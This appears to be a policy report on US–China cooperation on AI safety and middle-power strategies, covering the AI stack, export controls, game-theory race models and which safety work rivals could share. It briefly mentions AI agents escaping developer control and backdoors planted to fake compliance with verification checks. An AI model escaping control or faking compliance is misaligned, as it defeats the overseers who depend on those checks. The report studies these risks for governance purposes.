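# AI cooperation between rival powers, and the strategies of middle powers

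## The AI rivals, the middle powers and the terms used

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete for that lead. They also share some of its dangers. A model that helps criminals break into banks, or an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, can do damage in both countries. Researchers and diplomats have therefore asked whether the two governments could work together on AI safety despite their rivalry, and on which parts of it. Most other states buy their AI, or the chips it runs on, from American or Chinese firms, and have to decide how closely to tie themselves to either country. The *middle powers* have the most room to choose. These are states with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China across AI as a whole. They include Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, the United Kingdom, France,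 Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and writers often treat the European Union as one too.

### The AI stack, layer by layer

Any AI service, such as a program that reads X-rays, depends on a chain of other industries, usually called the *AI stack*. Its layers are minerals, energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, data, models and applications. No country leads in all of them. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, quotes an earlier Brookings report that calls self-sufficiency across the stack "structurally infeasible for almost any country".

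China is strongest in minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which makers of chips and electrical equipment need, and it has at times restricted exports of both. One purpose of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is to secure other sources of these minerals.

It is less clear which country has the advantage in energy. American data centres use more of it than those of any other region, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The survey puts the power capacity of AI data centres worldwide at about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state. China, however, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it has a larger supply to build on.

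The chip layer consists of several industries. American firms design most AI chips. Nvidia's make up over 60% of the world's AI *compute* (the processing capacity, chiefly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models), Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. These figures are estimates from revenue data and analysts' reports. Nvidia does not manufacture the chips it designs. TSMC, a contract manufacturer or "foundry" in Taiwan, makes virtually every leading AI chip. The high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those chips comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chip factories also need wafers, optics and lithography systems, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Brookings notes that the American industry depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for these. A middle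 power can therefore hold a place in this layer that neither leader could quickly fill. Few can hope to win such a place from scratch, because every level requires decades of accumulated expertise, according to Stanford HAI.

The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. Germany had 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. This ranking may not reflect each country's computing capacity, because the count does not account for the size of a site or how much computing it does. American firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main suppliers of cloud services, which let customers rent computing power, to most middle powers.

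No country clearly leads in data. Brookings sees an opening here for industrial countries, above all Japan, whose factories and machines produce operating records that competitors elsewhere cannot easily replicate.

Most of the attention goes to the model layer, especially to *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that the most capable models since 2023 all came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and the comparison covers models up to at least December 2025. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Stanford survey, put the American lead in model performance at less than three percentage points. Chinese developers also offer near-frontier *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download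 and run without the developer's continuing consent. Middle powers can use these models, but a government that can get a good Chinese model for almost nothing finds it harder to justify paying for its own. Some build their own anyway. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) lists Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, along with models from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

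Which country leads in applications, the top layer of the AI stack, depends on the measure. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. China is far ahead in factories, where it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

### The gap in figures

Most of the figures people quote when comparing the two leaders with everyone else come from the Stanford survey. The second count of models below comes from South Korea's science ministry, as cited by Brookings.

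| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Highest elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United Kingdom, $5.9 billion |
| Notable AI models, survey of April 2026 | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 |
| Notable AI models, later count | 59 | 35 | South Korea, 8 |

The investment row covers private funding of AI companies, mostly venture capital. It leaves out state money, which is substantial in China. Stanford HAI itself cautions that China's guidance funds, which the state sets up to invest in its own priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The ratio of 23 to 1 therefore overstates the American lead, though these numbers don't show by how much. Even so, $184 billion over more than two decades is less than private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Individual middle powers attracted far less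 private investment than either country, with $4.4 billion going to France, $4.3 billion to Canada, $1.8 billion to South Korea and $1.1 billion to Japan. Europe as a whole took in $20.9 billion, which is more than China's private total and about a fourteenth of the American one.

Counts of models are less reliable than their precision suggests. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or drew many citations, and a model with authors in two countries counts for both. The list also keeps growing after publication. The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before, while Stanford HAI, working from the updated database, found that releases fell in every major region. South Korea's count rose from five to eight after its government asked Stanford to look again at models launched in 2025, according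 to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. These problems don't change the order of the top three, but a difference of two or three models between middle powers means very little.

The gap is clearest in spending on buildings and equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the plans of five American companies for 2026 at as much as $828 billion in total. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) as much as $205 billion, Microsoft around $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Not all of this goes to AI. The technology writer Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tallies the companies' guidance and puts the total without SpaceX at $720–740 billion; in January the same four had planned about $640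 billion. By comparison, the European Union's programme for up to seven very large AI data centres aims to raise about €30 billion in public and private money. The American plans are vulnerable because they depend on patient investors. Four of the five companies spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and worry about the spending helped set off a sharp fall in share prices on 30 October.

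### How export controls work

A government with a lead in the stack can withhold technology from others, usually through export controls. These rules forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers or require the seller to get a licence first. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. An exporter has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a licence is required, BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. For decades the controlled items have included "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and military applications. On 7 October 2022 BIS issued new controls on advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the background. The law firm Akin Gump judged in its *International Trade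 Alert* that no control since the Cold War had been based on so broad a view of the impact of advanced computing.

American export controls can also apply to goods that never pass through the United States. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, an item made abroad falls under US controls if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. The Commerce Department's summary, *General Prohibition No. 3*, adds further conditions, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the rule several times since 2020. Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan that uses American software and machines. If BIS has put the Chinese company on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations under special restrictions, with the designation that triggers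 the rule, the foundry needs an American licence to ship the chips, although neither company is American. BIS did this to 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips in October 2023, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created further rules of this type to hold back the production of advanced chips, and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

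The long reach of the foreign direct product rule depends on how widely American technology is used abroad, as Nagpal notes in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*. A foundry complies because it cannot easily do without American tools. If it could, Washington would have much less leverage over it.

Controls can cover the use of a model as well as hardware. According to Brookings, a US directive in June 2026 required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A middle power that had built a public service on either model would have lost access to it, even if that country were an American ally.

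### Alignment, hedging and non-alignment

Three terms recur in accounts of how governments that depend on the two leaders have responded to this risk. *Alignment* means committing to one great power's technology and rules in return for access, protection or better terms. *Hedging* means keeping working ties with both powers, despite some disadvantages, as protection in case either one fails or applies pressure. *Non-alignment* means refusing on principle to join either power's bloc while dealing with both.

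The differences are easier to see in an invented state, Tarvia, which has thirty million people, a chemical industry that sells materials to chipmakers, and no frontier model of its own. Its health ministry wants AI in every hospital. An American group offers the best available chips and models if Tarvia keeps Chinese equipment out of its data centres and copies US export rules. A Chinese company offers to build a data centre cheaply and run open-weight models in it, and Beijing wants Tarvia to join a new Chinese-led international body on AI.

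If Tarvia aligns with Washington, it signs the American contract with the exclusivity clause. Its hospitals get better models sooner, but Tarvia loses the Chinese offer, most of its bargaining power at the next renewal, and any ready substitute if a later US administration changes the licence terms.

If Tarvia hedges, it negotiates away the exclusivity clause and accepts fewer chips in return. Most hospitals run on the American service, while a second data centre runs Chinese open-weight models, and engineers practise moving patient records from one to the other. Tarvia pays for capacity it hopes never to need, and American and Chinese officials wonder which side it supports.

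A non-aligned Tarvia might buy exactly the same equipment as a hedging one, so purchase records alone often won't distinguish them. But the non-aligned government announces that it will join no AI bloc, turns down the exclusivity clause and the seat in the Chinese-led body for the same stated reason, and puts its diplomatic effort into rules that bind both leaders. The hedger would take a side if the terms became good enough or the danger of a cut-off faded, whereas the non-aligned government has publicly ruled that out and would suffer politically for going back on it.

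Real governments' choices are less clear-cut than Tarvia's. Kazakhstan, for example, has joined both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, the China-led body launched in July 2026. A state in any of the three positions can also specialise, as Tarvia might in chip materials, or pool money and computing with its neighbours. Much of this is called *sovereign AI*, meaning a state's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A state can have sovereign AI without making everything at home.

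### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

Scholars do not agree on what to call the ways the two leaders could work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes this disagreement and defines three terms. *Coordination* means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. *Collaboration* means pursuing a shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes did in a joint safety research and testing exercise. *Cooperation* covers both.

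The distinction matters more between rivals than between allies. Two governments can make the same promise on the same day without either seeing inside the other's laboratories. Joint testing brings one side's experts close to the other's models and methods, and so to secrets they could use. Neither example had to overcome that difficulty between Washington and Beijing, because one required no joint work and the other was between allies.

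### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence address different questions about whether rivals can cooperate. Game-theory models show when two self-interested rivals would choose to cooperate, given assumptions about what each stands to gain or lose, but those assumptions may not fit the American and Chinese governments. Technical assessments compare areas of safety research by how much a partner could learn or misuse. Studies of *verification*, the procedures by which one party checks another's claims about its AI systems, chips or conduct, examine whether a government could detect a broken promise. Cold War cases show whether enemies have shared safety technology before, and on what conditions. The diplomatic record since 2023 shows what American and Chinese officials have agreed. Counts of joint research papers show how much scientists in the rival countries still work together.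 Surveys record what people say they want, and simulation exercises record what they do in an imagined crisis.

Policy analyses of the middle powers set out the available strategies and the case for each. Measurements of dependence show how much of a country's AI comes from American or Chinese suppliers, so they can be used to check claims of independence. Country case studies describe what governments did after choosing a strategy, and what they spent or gave up as a result. Votes at the United Nations and declarations at summits show which side a government will take in public, which may not be the side that supplies its chips.

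## Game-theory models of cooperation between rivals

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model lists the players, their options, and their *payoffs*, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The modeller then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

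### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. People who think nobody can stop the AI race often have this game in mind, reasoning that if their side doesn't build it, the other side will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that view.

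In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, but one who hunts the stag without help catches nothing. Each wants to cooperate if the other will, so the obstacle is doubt about the partner, not the temptation to cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. They argue that it fits a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because such a race would make great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely.

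The same two states can move from one game to the other as the harm from a disaster grows. Suppose each state develops AI either carefully or fast, and the winner gets a prize worth 10. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 5 in expectation. If only one is fast, it wins. In a disaster, each state loses *D* and neither gets the prize. The chance of a disaster is zero if both are careful, 0.1 if one is fast and 0.15 if both are.

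When *D* is 10, a state that alone chooses speed has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and gaining 10, and a 10% chance of losing 10. Its expected payoff is therefore (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8. The same calculation gives the other results.

| Choices | One state's payoff | *D* = 10 | *D* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.5 × 10 | 5 | 5 |
| This state alone fast | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *D* | 8 | 4 |
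| Both fast | 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × *D* | 2.75 | −3.25 |
| This state alone careful | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × *D* | −1 | −5 |

When *D* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 8 from speed and 5 from care if its rival is careful, and 2.75 from speed and −1 from care if its rival is fast. Speed is better either way, so both states choose it and get 2.75 each, though each would get 5 if both chose care.

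With *D* at 50, care now gives a higher payoff than speed against a careful rival (5 rather than 4), but speed is still better against a fast one (−3.25 rather than −5). Mutual care is therefore now an equilibrium alongside mutual speed, which makes the game a stag hunt.

The better choice then depends on the probability *p* that the rival will be careful. Care has an expected value of 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 5. Speed has an expected value of 4*p* − 3.25(1 − *p*), or 7.25*p* − 3.25. Care is better when 2.75*p* is more than 1.75, so *p* must be above about 64%. A government that thought its rival was 60% likely to be careful would still choose speed, although mutual care is the best outcome for both.

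When *D* is below 40, speed is better than care whether the rival is careful or races. Between 40 and 85, the states are in a stag hunt, and the trust they need to choose care falls as *D* grows, to about 6% when *D* is 80. Above 85, care is better even against a rival that races.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people. It warns that only the order of the payoffs in a similar table deserves much weight. The order is enough to tell the two games apart, but the 64% also depends on the exact numbers, so it is only an illustration.

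Rivals may also play several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models choose in such games, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, two governments could agree on safe practices while still competing over capability.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work starts from. In it, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

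Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If a team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other. With *n* teams, the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more, and more precautions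 when μ is large.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

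In this model, more competitors generally raise the risk, and so does more information. When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and it has to drop most of them to stay in front if the runner-up is close behind. Teams that can't tell how close the race is don't have this reason to cut precautions. However, extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of skill (μ) are both low, but the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

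The number of teams in the real AI race is unclear. There are two if Washington and Beijing direct their developers, and many more if the companies decide for themselves.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each team sets its safety level once and cannot respond to what its rivals do later, and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) offers an alternative model in which the race runs over many rounds and only the unsafe developer bears the risk, so a rival's haste no longer endangers a careful developer.

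### When disaster is worse than defeat

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one. Exactly one country develops AGI, though the other still gains something from using it later. Both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable, which is the same shift as in the worked example. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

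Real rivals are rarely equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the gap between a frontrunner and a laggard, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible. Both states pause if they fear disaster enough, and both race if they fear it less than a rival's victory, especially when they are closely matched. Under other conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In a fourth case, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. This outcome can't occur in the symmetric example above, and it is a reason for a leader to be wary of pausing alone.

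Roussel and his co-authors add that growing fear of AI is making a mutual pause more plausible, citing expert statements, government actions and public opinion surveys. The statements and surveys reflect the views of researchers and the public, which the governments that would have to agree to a pause may not share. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

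*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about races already under way. In its model, a state expects its rival to press ahead regardless, and the winner takes nearly the whole prize. A state that waits would suffer as much from its rival's disaster as from its own. The harm from a disaster is therefore the same whether the state races or waits, so only the prize affects its decision.

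The worked example reproduces this effect if one fast state is as dangerous as two, with a 0.15 chance of disaster in either case. Against a fast rival, the payoff is then −0.15*D* for care and 4.25 − 0.15*D* for speed, so speed is better by 4.25 however large *D* is. Mutual care can still be an equilibrium, but a state that is sure its rival is racing will never choose care.

Tan's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues depends largely on whether one state's restraint reduces the danger when the other state races. If one reckless project is enough to cause the disaster, restraint by the other side achieves little. But a large enough *D* can deter both sides from racing if haste on each side adds to the danger. Tan doubts that smaller disasters would serve as a warning, since the winner would still take everything afterwards. He proposes making whoever causes a disaster liable for it and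 giving the loser a share of the prize. The second remedy looks more practical between great powers, because no court could easily make either of them pay damages.

### What rivals know about each other

"Racing to the Precipice" suggests that rivals should withhold information from each other. Models in which the players can react to each other mostly suggest the opposite. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until they stop for good, and the danger depends on how far the leader has advanced. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns of the other's stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

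Trust also affects the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. If the side in the lead knows how capable its rival is, it can work out how many precautions it must drop to stay ahead. Knowing whether a rival has stopped lets a side hold back in return. An agreement between the United States and China would mainly require each side to know whether the other has stopped.

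The later paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, and the top speed of development is 1. Danger arises whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. Firms can race at top speed or *pace* themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

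In the simplest case the rate of disaster, λ, is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is. The results then depend on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
- If λ lies between the two, either can be an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, which correspond to *D* = 40 and *D* = 85 in the worked example. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while before release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough.

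The players in both models are profit-maximising firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Relative gains

In the worked example, each state cares only about its own payoff. Realist scholars of international relations object that states also care about what their rivals get, since a rival may turn its gains into military strength. A deal that benefits both states can then fail because one gains more than the other, which scholars call the problem of *relative gains*. For instance, a shared safety method might help one side more if the other lacked enough chips to use it widely.

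In the example, even a little of this concern can undo cooperation. Suppose each state subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. With *D* at 50, mutual care is now worth 5 − 5*w* to each state. Lone speed is worth 4 + 5*w*, because the careful rival's loss of 5 counts as a gain. Once *w* is above 0.1, lone speed is worth more than mutual care, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

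If *w* is 1, only the gap between the two states matters, and *D* doesn't affect the comparison because a disaster hurts both equally. A lone fast state is ahead by 9 on average whether *D* is 10 or 10 million. Few governments would accept their own ruin just because their rival was ruined too, so real values of *w* are probably well below 1, though they need not be very high to matter.

Enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, since it lowers the value a team puts on a rival's success. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Cooperation on safety would then partly cause better relations, whereas the other models treat it as a result of them.

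### The transparency–security trade-off

Even when two states both want a deal, each needs to know that the other is keeping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is very expensive. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the *transparency–security trade-off*.

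They derive the amount of inspection a deal needs. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

In this formula, λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect the effort. *S* is the most the cheat could lose if the deal ends, *G* is what it would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of the effort. Suppose λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of catching a violation. If inspections that thorough would also show an enemy where to strike, the inspected state will refuse them, leaving no workable deal even though both states would gain from one.

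Without this trade-off, the two sides in the model can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because they can agree on inspections as thorough as they need. When arms control fails in the model, the cause is therefore the danger of letting inspectors in, not distrust alone.

That danger depends on what is being limited and where. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of nuclear weapons, are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into warheads is a small job that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing. To rule it out, inspectors would need access to all those bases. A closed state also has more to lose from inspections because its other secrets are less widely known.

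Coe and Vaynman test the idea on several historical cases. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count. Britain resisted the inspections that wider limits would have required because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

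The arms races in the study make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

AI has several of the features that make the trade-off severe. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write that states in general want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones, which is difficult. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its civilian and military forms are often identical in function, so monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as watermarks or separate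 hardware.

The trade-off would matter most for agreements that require access to models and data centres, and much less for a simple exchange of warnings. Methods that confirm compliance while revealing little else would ease it.

### How safety work could speed up the race

A state may hold back a powerful AI system because it can't control the system. If joint safety research solves that problem, the state can use the system, and rushing becomes less dangerous. Cooperation on safety could then encourage the race it was meant to make safer.

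The worked example can produce this result. Suppose *D* stays at 50 and shared methods halve the chance of disaster, to 0.05 with one fast state and 0.075 with two. Two careful states still get 5 each. If only one state is fast, it gets 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, and the careful one gets −2.5. Two fast states get 0.875 each. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma again. Two states that had trusted each other enough to be careful would now both race, raising the chance of disaster from zero to 7.5%.

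If the two states were already racing, however, the same research cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to 7.5% and raises each state's payoff from −3.25 to 0.875. Anyone who believes the race is already under way therefore has less reason to worry about this objection.

The effect of the research also depends on what it improves. Suppose it makes careful development quicker, so that a careful state wins the prize 40% of the time against a fast one. Then, even with *D* at only 10, a state that goes fast while its rival is careful gets 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4. If both are careful, each gets 5, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

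*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes both effects. A lower risk of disaster favours racing, as the objection assumes. Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because the safe speed is then closer to top speed and a firm gives up less by keeping to it. With the values used earlier, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the upper cut-off from 1 to 0.2, so a fifth of the danger is enough to stop constant racing from being an equilibrium. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate and does not increase capability. The objection is strongest where that assumption fails, for example with a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful to an army. Rivals therefore have reason to choose joint research topics carefully.

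### Inputs nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the chance of disaster under careful or fast development. Roussel and colleagues set the chance at 15% for a state that races, a figure they chose after reading surveys of experts. In those surveys, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. These figures are opinions, and they vary widely. The models also require an estimate of how much careful development would reduce the danger, which an estimate of the overall risk does not provide.

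Small errors in the risk estimate can change the game. In the worked example with *D* at 50, if a lone fast state runs a risk of 8% instead of 10%, its payoff is 5.2. That is more than the 5 from mutual care, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar threshold. The total payoff is 59 for mutual safety and 68 for mutual haste before any deduction for risk, so mutual haste is worse only if the risk is above about 13%. Experimenters can choose the risk, but for real states it is unknown.

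The size of the winner's advantage is just as uncertain, because nobody has won such a race yet. Nobody has measured how much each government minds the other's gains, how likely it thinks the other is to be careful, how quickly it would discover a broken promise, or how much militarily useful information an inspector could learn. Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones does provide a rough proxy for the gap in capability.

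There are also some hints about the order of preferences. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Players in a stag hunt have the same preferences. But such preferences are easy to express, and both men run companies. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

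Most of these models also treat each side as a single decision-maker, although an American president who wanted to be careful would still have to persuade several companies that are racing each other. Most leave out everyone else, including the middle powers, which bargain with their suppliers on less equal terms than the rivals do with each other.

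## Technical assessments: which areas of AI safety work rivals could share

AI safety work ranges from agreeing on what counts as an accident to making a model attack a computer network under supervision. A rival could learn much more that it might misuse from joining the network test than from helping to write the definition. Governments advise researchers to check a foreign partner's identity, military links and presence on sanctions lists, but give them little help in judging which parts of AI safety work are dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues sorted these activities by risk to fill this gap.

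### Four risks of working with a rival

Joint safety work may advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including harmful ones. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model both safer and more useful. A state might object to joint work because it wants such gains for itself, or because it thinks nobody should have them yet. The second reason also counts against doing the research alone.

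A state may also gain less from joint work than its rival does, which is the problem of relative gains again. This worries the leading state most, since a partner that is behind has more to learn from the project's results, expertise and equipment.

A project can expose secrets about technology other than AI. For example, to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know in detail how that infrastructure works, and few governments would share that information with a rival. Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm by planting a *backdoor* (a hidden way into a system) or using borrowed computing power for other purposes.

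*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier guide to unofficial US–China dialogues, raises the concern that experts might reveal, even unintentionally, how capable their own country's AI is. This list has no separate entry for that risk. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing its models for help with a certain weapon, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models can now provide it.

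### The sixteen judgements

Bucknall and colleagues applied their four risks to four areas of work:

- Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model.
- Protocols and best practices are written procedures. They include developers' safety frameworks, definitions of incidents and standards for protecting models from theft.
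- Infrastructure means the shared computing clusters and software that safety researchers use.
- Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and rarely improves the system | Minimal: partners can limit checks to properties both already know about | Minimal to moderate: chip-based methods may require hardware secrets | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance |
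| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides already have that knowledge | Minimal: partners can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have bent standards to their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also serve capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it for its own models, but partners might notice | Moderate: shared systems may build on national ones | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
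| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include ways to draw more ability out of a model | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those ways | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests rely on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: sharing a benchmark gives little opening, joint testing gives more |

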